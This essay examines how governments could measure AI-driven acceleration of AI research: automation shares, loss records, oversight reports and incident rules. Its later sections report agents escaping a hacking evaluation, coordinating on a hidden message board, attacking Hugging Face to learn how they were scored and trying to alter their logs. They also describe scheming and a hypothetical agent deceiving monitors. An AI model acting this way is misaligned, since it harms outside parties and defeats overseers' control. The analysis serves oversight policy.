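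The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They say this assumption could make the frontier-experiment result "badly wrong", because it effectively holds the number of such experiments constant.

A ceiling on the speed of software progress might also be quite high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard formula in which computing power limits progress, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. The acceleration would eventually stop, but at that speed, years of progress would take months.

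### What the spending split would show

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives r from how a company divides its research spending. It assumes that the company spends efficiently, so an extra dollar adds as much to research effort whether it goes to staff, experiments or AI labour. Each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Research effort therefore grows at the average of the three inputs' growth rates, weighted by their spending shares, and r is the growth rate of software divided by that average.

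Some invented numbers show how much the split can matter. Suppose that staff, experiments and AI labour grow at rates of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0 a year, and software at 1.1. If the company spends 60% on staff, 30% on experiments and 10% on AI labour, research effort grows at 1.04 and r is 1.06. Changing only the shares, to 30%, 50% and 20%, raises the growth rate of research effort to 1.24 and lowers r to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

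The split also affects the dispute about experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with σ equal to 1, in which fixed computing power slows progress without capping it. They then multiply r by the share of spending that does not go to computing for experiments. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, a computing share of 59%. A broader count raises this share to about 75%, and they use two-thirds. Multiplying by the remaining third puts every estimate of r below 1.

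A reported share could reverse that conclusion. In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate of 1.89 stays above 1 only if computing for experiments takes less than 47% of research spending. Their computer-vision estimate of 1.26 stays above 1 only if the share is below 21%. But the share hardly matters if labour can easily replace experiments, and no plausible share permits an explosion if labour can't replace them at all.

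Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI systems for research. Such data would help test their estimate of how close the industry is to self-sustaining AI progress. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining when a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

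Other estimates the paper cites imply that one extra point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. On those numbers, AI labour would have to make up between half and all of research spending to reach the threshold, and today's 9% would correspond to a share of 30% to 60%. If companies reported much less than that, either the engineers are overestimating the help they get or the conversion is wrong. The conversion is more likely to be wrong, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

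Companies would need to use the same definitions for these reports to work. The press report that Whitfill and Wu used put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at one-third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the same year, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went into final training runs and 90% went into experiments. The ratio of experiments to training is 27 times as high in the second account as in the first, presumably because the two separate research from training differently. Coding agents that launch their own experiments will also make it harder to separate experiments from AI labour.

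Calculating r requires the growth rate of software as well as the split. In Tadepalli's model, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the growth of research inputs would remove only 11%. The model probably understates the value of the spending figures because it leaves out computing for experiments. Still, the result suggests that a rule covering only spending would miss the more useful number.

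### Data, stubborn tasks and slow steps

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by having models learn from their own attempts, which works because a program can check the answers. Much of AI research is also easy to check, but checking results in biology often requires a slow laboratory experiment. The proposed split has no category for data, although Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input and found very few estimates of what companies pay for it. Ho and Whitfill say they might think an explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data.

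Tadepalli estimates how far tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the rest of research, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work humans still do. His central estimate for this kind of progress is 3.45, where an explosion requires more than 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The method assumes that longer tasks are harder, but choosing a research direction may take a person an afternoon and still be among the last things AI does well. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 types of task, but it published only totals, so Tadepalli could not use the classification.

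For slow steps such as training runs, companies can trade size for speed. In Forethought's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the developer uses part of the gain to make the run three times shorter and the rest to make the system ten times larger. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the trip around the feedback loop can get no shorter. (He uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity that is above 1 in the same cases.)

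Chan and colleagues specify only the spending split. For the bottlenecks themselves, companies could report figures such as these:

| Reported figure | Question it would narrow | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per experiment, relative to the largest training run | Do experiments have to grow with frontier models? | Whether smaller experiments would have worked as well |
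| Spending on data, and the share of training data that AI generates | How much does progress depend on data from people? | Whether methods that work for code will work where checking is slow |
| Staff hours by type of task, with the tasks that AI has taken over | Which tasks resist automation? | How much the last few would hold up the rest |
| Length of training runs and time between model generations | Are the slow steps getting shorter? | How short they can become |

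The size of experiments probably deserves priority, because the widest disagreement depends on it and a company could presumably get it from records of what its chips have run. But a company with plenty of chips may run large experiments because it has the capacity, and its records would not show how well its research would go without them.

### Limits of reporting

Every historical estimate of r comes from a period when computing power was growing fast. Some apparent software progress may have come from the extra chips, or have been possible only because of them. Forethought estimates r at 1 to 4 from the historical evidence and lowers this to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, but the adjustment is a judgement. While companies keep buying chips, more years of accurate reports would not remove the difficulty of separating the effects of software research from those of added hardware.

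Experiments might show how much additional computing power or labour would speed up research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. This would be expensive at a frontier company, so Cunningham and colleagues offer cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Adding that question to a standard report would take almost no effort, though the answers would only be opinions.

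The model may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it on inputs and productivity that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over in a few years. The model also assumes that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If AI systems become better researchers than any human, historical values of r could be too low.

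A company also could not report how long r would stay above 1. r must eventually fall, because there must be a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability.

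## Reports on automation and the pace of progress

Better estimates of r would help governments judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. To detect one that has already begun, Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. The first could be measured, for example, by the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the second by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

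A government would need reports on both automation and the pace of progress. A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still progress at the old pace if experiments or decisions limit its speed. Progress can also speed up with little automation, because the company bought more chips or fixed a fault in its training. The worrying pattern is a rising share of work done by AI together with faster progress that growth in staff and computing power can't explain.

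### What the companies count now

AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, who take the numbers from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure does not show who decided that the company needed the code. It also covers only part of the work of building a model, which Anthropic divides into engineering and research. Writing code is one part of engineering, along with setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs.

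The 26% figure for August 2026 is broader. It is the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models, according to the company's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Using models makes the estimate easy to repeat every month, but a new model may rate the same work more generously than an older one did, and part of any rise would then come from the change of model doing the rating.

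Accounts of the rise to 26% give different starting points. Anthropic's post gives a share of under 1% in February, while Chan and colleagues give 1% in March. Both figures are probably from the same trend, and the difference hardly matters because the share then grew by 25 percentage points in about five months. The weighting of tasks matters more. If AI completes five one-hour tasks alone and people do five nine-hour tasks, AI's share is 50% when every task counts equally and 10% when tasks are weighted by length.

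OpenAI measures its coding agents' effort by adding up the time they spend running and dividing by a standard eight-hour day. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 of these agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working day and night for each person. Before June, the organisation used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

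Running time is a poor measure of work done, because a faster model lowers the figure for the same task and an agent stuck in a loop raises it. Use also varies widely between researchers, which the average doesn't show. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, but the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000, so a minority probably accounts for much of the total.

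OpenAI's data on human intervention are more informative. An AI classifier reviewed the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rates may overstate the agents' performance because the analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and open-ended research is more likely than debugging to have them. A one-line hint and a complete change of plan also count equally as interventions.

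OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company points out that its computing power had also grown a lot.

### Measuring the pace

Algorithmic efficiency usually means training efficiency, the measure used in estimates of r. If last year's method took 100 units of computing power to reach a given score and this year's takes 40, efficiency has risen 2.5-fold. But the number depends on the scale of the test, because some improvements, like the transformer, help large models most.

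Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. A design called mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient for a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Two companies measuring at different scales could then honestly report a 10% gain and a fourfold gain from the same idea. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

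The number also depends on whether better training data count as an algorithmic improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tests the effects of data and methods separately, using models trained with combinations of public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, efficiency grew by about 88% a year with data included and 24% a year without. The models were tiny by current standards, and nobody outside the companies can say whether the split is similar at the frontier.

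Estimates of a whole company's pace are just as sensitive to method. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on tasks with clear answers, which supplied most of the evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

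METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that a new training method may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody attributed that increase to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the same method may explain it. METR's view deserves more weight because it saw internal evidence that the blogger did not, but public benchmark scores are consistent with either explanation.

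### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI released a series of numbers that let outsiders do their own analysis. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The test is to show the finished model text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

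loss = −(1/N) × (log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>)

and perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup>. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Loss and log-perplexity are the same number.

Pachocki hopes that companies will use the measure to pace themselves. They would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

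Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR two days later. They plotted the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. Their chart includes an unreleased internal model, which they left out of the fit.

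Loss began falling faster in February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in half a year of 2026 than in the previous three years, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This striking result comes from a short table of numbers, and nobody outside OpenAI could have obtained it a week earlier. The cause of the break is harder to establish. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up through ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power.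 gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim to know that it is right.

The measurement may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and loss per token rises even though the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later progress look more sudden. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, and a sevenfold change seems a lot for a new tokenizer to explain.

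Loss also doesn't measure any of the progress made after pretraining. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though later training improved OpenAI's models enormously. The clearest example is GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

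The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss broke sharply from its trend but broader capability indexes did not. In a lightly reviewed note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to think for longer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the explanation.

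Cotra and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. To tell whether the cause was automation or catching up, outsiders would need at least the computing power behind each model, the date its training ended, and some account of which improvements came from AI. A reporting rule could require labs to disclose all three.

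Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies that reached the limit could do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or use the wait to find better ways to train. These objections to a cap matter much less for a reporting duty, where loss would be one figure among several.

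### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a company adopts 1,000 changes to its training code in one month. AI systems write 999 small fixes, and a researcher contributes the one change that produces nearly all of the month's progress. AI's share is 99.9% by number but close to nothing by value. The reverse can happen if an AI system finds the decisive idea while people do routine maintenance.

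The share of code written by AI can already overstate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI wrote 90% of the code and everything else stayed the same, engineers could in principle produce ten times as much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the real gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and uses AI to add 400 lines of scripts it would otherwise have done without, AI writes 80% of the team's code without replacing any human work.

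One way to deal with this is to weight each improvement by the computing power it saves, which some companies already measure. Another is to count the improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests this second measure. Deciding who deserves first authorship takes judgement, but researchers already do it whenever they publish a paper. The count would also show when AI starts to supply the ideas as well as the labour, which is the change that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

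The code share also counts code as the AI's work when a person picked the problem, specified the solution and decided to keep it. Reports could record separately who proposed, wrote, checked and approved each change. OpenAI has taken a step towards this by sorting its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. It found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens.

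Tokens are the wrong unit for measuring AI's role in research decisions. An instruction to drop one experiment and double the budget of another takes a dozen words, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines. AI could therefore be making most of a company's research decisions even if planning accounted for a tiny share of the AI's output.

Two companies that work in the same way can also report different numbers. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. If a rival had the same staff and agents but counted only the 60% of people who run research themselves, it would report 5.2 agent-workdays per human workday instead of 3.1. For code, one company might count every line AI drafted as AI-written, while another might count only the lines that no human edited.

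Staff surveys are also hard to compare. When METR (2026) surveyed people in May, the median estimates were that AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A company that asked about speed would report a larger effect than one that asked about value. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier METR research showing that people estimate such effects poorly.

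### Reasons to report high or low

Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which favours a high figure for automation. But a company whose safety policy sets a threshold has a reason to prefer a low figure. In a mild example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

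Both statements are true, but "less than two" and "about two" give readers different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the wording may well have been sincere. Still, a rule that depended on a factor of two would give every company a reason to round down.

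A company can use the same raw number for both purposes. A fourfold gain in staff productivity is impressive to a customer. It also looks safe by Anthropic's estimate, which argued that doubling overall progress by this route would take a gain about ten times larger than the one the company observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double progress, which would put a fourfold gain close to the threshold. A report that gave only the productivity gain would leave this dispute open, so companies should also have to state how they convert it into a rate of progress.

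### What standards and audits would fix

Accountants and statisticians routinely deal with much of this kind of confusion. A standard could fix the unit of work, the weights, which people count in the denominator, and how to treat code that humans edit. It could require companies to re-rate a sample of old work whenever they change the rating model, so that more lenient ratings aren't mistaken for a jump in automation. It could also require them to report loss per character instead of per token, which removes the tokenizer problem. An auditor could test every company's models on the same private text, which would make their scores comparable and keep the text out of the training data.

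An auditor with access to the records could then draw a random sample of changes, rate them independently and compare the results with the company's figures. That would catch work moved between categories to stay below a threshold. Comparing public reports with internal ones would catch selective wording, such as describing 1.97 as "not yet by a factor of 2".

Audits would do less to stop companies from adapting their behaviour to the measure. If a rule counted only work done without human involvement, a company could have an employee click "approve" on every task and accurately report an automation share near zero, even if AI did most of the work. Asking for several measures helps, because a company that moves one will usually have trouble moving the others the same way. Data on review times, for instance, would show approvals that took only two seconds.

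Mowshowitz suggests that the first reports need not be comparable between companies, since how each company's own models progress matters most at first. This is sensible for detecting the start of an intelligence explosion, which will appear as a change within one company before it appears in any ranking. The companies may not resist much. OpenAI writes that it and its competitors "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself, which goes further than the confidential reports in the September 2026 paper.

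### CSET's priority indicators

The CSET workshop took place in July 2025, with researchers from AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters. Toner and colleagues marked the indicators that seemed especially valuable and those that seemed especially feasible to collect now. The overlap with the September paper is considerable, but the priorities differ:

| CSET indicator inside companies | CSET's mark | Place in the September 2026 paper |
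|---|---|---|
| Size and sophistication of tasks given to AI | Valuable | Close to the share of research contributions |
| Measurements of research progress, such as computing power needed for a fixed loss | Valuable and feasible | The pace of progress |
| Researchers' own impressions | Valuable and feasible | Absent |
| Gap between internal and public models | Feasible | Absent |
| Split of research spending | None | Named, for estimating r |
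| Kinds of task that research involves | None | Partly, under hard-to-automate tasks |
| Hiring and layoffs of research staff | None | Absent |

The gap between internal and public models is the most useful addition. A company can state it in months, and it would give a government a direct measure of the progress outsiders cannot see. METR's experience with surveys makes researchers' impressions look less promising as a formal indicator than they did in 2025, but they may still give the earliest hint of where the bottlenecks are.

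CSET's list also includes measures that need no disclosure, such as the length of tasks AI can complete and how well it handles "messy" tasks with vague goals. These benchmarks may give earlier warning, because AI systems acquire an ability before companies reorganise their work around it. Data from inside the companies reflect real use but may arrive late. Toner and colleagues also warn that a strict legal duty to disclose could backfire. Some participants with government experience said that companies already share a good deal informally, and that lawyers might stop this once disclosure became compulsory.

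The workshop found that better data may not end the argument. People who expect an explosion treat each bottleneck as temporary, and people who expect a plateau think that AI has so far automated only the easy tasks. Either view is consistent with a report that AI does 26% of the work, or 60%. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. The unmarked indicator on kinds of task addresses this problem. If people keep finding new work that AI cannot yet do, they may remain central to research however fast it moves. If the list of such work shrinks from one report to the next, the case for a plateau gets weaker.

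## Reports on internal use, oversight and incidents

Chan and colleagues propose a third group of reports because a government could know how much of a company's research AI does, and how fast its models are improving, without knowing whether anyone is in control of the work. Companies would describe how they decide to widen the internal use of AI research systems, how people oversee those systems, and where the systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. These are decisions in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as starting a large training run or giving an AI system wider permissions. Companies would also report incidents involving internal systems.

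### Why the risk begins before release

In April 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published the first full statement of the problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that the most capable AI systems will always exist first inside the companies that build them. Companies will want to use these systems for AI research straight away, because researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. The internal version of a system may also have wider permissions and fewer safeguards than the version customers get.

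The primer describes two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly give research work to a "scheming" system, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could gain access to more and more resources, and the company might even assign it to safety research. The other is that a company gains enormous power through an intelligence explosion that nobody outside has noticed.

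Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use begins, limit who may use a system and for what, and set up a dedicated team and board to supervise these decisions. They also wanted companies to write a system card, the safety document that usually accompanies a public release, before internal use, and to share it with selected staff and government agencies. They acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way on whether companies were using internal systems with little scrutiny, but such evidence emerged in 2026.

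### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an isolated environment without internet access, on a set of 898 security tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and some of those may be impossible.

Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and sent about 70,000 messages on it. Agents got onto the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they took over servers and obtained private data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. None of this was part of their task. Some agents that came across the board refused to take part.

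The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

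OpenAI ran these evaluations without two kinds of safeguard. It had switched off the filters that stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because refusals would have prevented the tests from measuring how well the models could hack. It also did not use its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, although it ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because a monitor can watch a test without affecting the result.

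Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

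In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. A security alert on 27 June also led staff to the board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The repair happened to wipe the board, but the evaluations resumed and the agents had built a new one by 8 July.

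OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board. Mowshowitz's account, in which OpenAI detected the board only after the break-in, is therefore true of those leaders. Others at the company knew about the board earlier, so there was information that a reporting rule could have covered.

Most of what the public knows about these missed signs comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. But according to the news site Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

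The incident supports Apollo's warning about weak internal safeguards more than its warning about scheming. The agents were trying to pass a test, which is a much smaller aim than the hidden goals Stix and colleagues had in mind. But OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

According to Gioino, Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests run without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Meta has disclosed a similar case. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

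### Permissions and decisions

The September 2026 paper gives only a line to each of the reports in this group. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), has much more detail on how to produce them. It suggests that each company keep a list of what its AI systems may do without human approval, what they may do subject to review, and what they may not do.

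Comparing two such lists would show how internal use has widened. For example, an agent might need approval for experiments on more than 100 chips at the time of one report, but only for those on more than 10,000 by the next. The September paper also proposes reporting the procedure for making such a change, which would presumably include who approved it and on what evidence. Neither the lists nor the procedure would have revealed the Hugging Face incident, because the agents obtained access that nobody had granted.

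Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a short survey each time a company makes a high-stakes decision, to find out what part AI played in it. The people responsible would say whether an AI system supplied the options, analysed the data, drafted the decision memo, or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe how they checked its work. Companies could add these questions to the form that managers already sign before a large training run.

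The survey is useful because human approval can obscure how much of the work AI did. Suppose an AI system proposes three research plans, predicts the results of each and recommends the second, and a manager approves it after ten minutes. Officially, the manager made the decision, but the survey would record that AI did nearly everything else. The answers would be subjective, though, and researchers might play down the AI's role to protect their reputations.

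At OpenAI, people made the most important decisions in June and July, which were to let the evaluation continue after the alert and to restart it after the outage. The survey would therefore have shown nothing unusual.

### Oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, the expertise, staff and tools that a company could use. Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But the systems also produce more work for people to check.

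OpenAI had monitors that could have overseen its hacking tests, but it did not use them there. A report listing which training runs and evaluations each monitor covered would have revealed this gap before any agent misbehaved. Of all the proposed reports, this one had the best chance of preventing the incident, if it was detailed enough. A general statement that OpenAI monitored its most important internal systems would have been roughly true but would have hidden the problem.

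OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also achieves little if staff let the activity continue, as they did in June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A useful oversight report would include the number of these alerts and how often staff kept to the 30-minute limit.

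Companies could also measure whether human review works. They would randomly sample AI-produced code, data analyses and training-run logs, record how each item was reviewed, and track the defects found later. Suppose 2 in 100 carefully reviewed code changes prove faulty, compared with 9 in 100 that someone only skimmed. Careful review is then probably catching faults that skimming misses, unless the two groups of changes differed in difficulty. If the rate for carefully reviewed changes later rises from 2 to 6 in 100, and the review is still as careful, the AI's work has become harder to oversee.

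This would take a lot of work for anything other than code. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a data analysis is defective, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years. Companies may also mean different things by "review", from a quick glance to a full audit.

### How soon an incident report would have arrived

Incident reports are the only part of this group that would have described the events themselves. How early one arrived would have depended on the deadline and on which event started the clock. The agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The table uses the 72-hour deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act and the 15-day deadline in California's law, and assumes for the moment that each event would have required a report:

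| Event that starts the clock | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board and unauthorised internet access | Early June | Mid-June |
| 27 June: a security alert leads staff to the board | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: security staff open an incident after the outage | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 23 July | 4 August |

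The choice of starting event changes the date of the report by about seven weeks, much more than the choice of deadline does. By law, the reporting period usually begins when the company "discovers" an incident, but a company of thousands can discover something in stages. If one team's observation counts as discovery, the government could have heard about the board a month before the attack, but if responsible leaders must first understand what has happened, the report would have arrived after OpenAI's public statement.

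A report in late May that test agents were leaving each other notes and had reached the internet might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff did not think a similar discovery in June was serious enough to stop the evaluation, and an official with less technical knowledge might well have agreed. The report might still have helped, because someone senior at OpenAI would have had to read and sign it. The company's main failure was that the people who had seen the board and the people handling the outage did not put their information together.

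### An example under California's law

California already requires incident reports. Suppose, for example, an AI agent doing ordinary research, outside any evaluation, sabotages an experiment on 1 March 2027 and deceives the company's monitoring system to hide it. The company finds out on 20 March.

The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or bodily injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The invented case would probably qualify as the fourth kind.

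The company has 15 days from discovery, so its report is due by 4 April, nearly five weeks after the sabotage. If it found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report if it learns more.

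The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal, linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office or the state's attorney general may pass the report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so the public would probably first see this incident reflected in a summary in early 2028.

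Four items are too few for a government to judge how well a company controls its systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would add the task, the model, how independently it was working, how severe the incident was and how the company detected it. They would also ask whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had simply misunderstood its instructions. The method of detection is especially informative because an incident caught by a monitor within minutes suggests much better oversight than one reported by a victim a week later.

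The Hugging Face attack did not require a report. A state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some exclusion makes sense, because companies test models to provoke bad behaviour and would otherwise have to report every successful test. But that reason no longer applies once an agent leaves the test environment and damages someone else's computers. A better rule would exempt misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report on any that gets out.

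### Incidents that nobody detects

A company can report only what it detects, and detection is getting harder. Dawn Song, a co-author of the September paper, has said that humans can no longer watch the agents unaided. The scale of the Hugging Face incident supports her. The main attack lasted three days, but one person would need about 24 working days to read the incident's 70,000 messages at ten seconds each.

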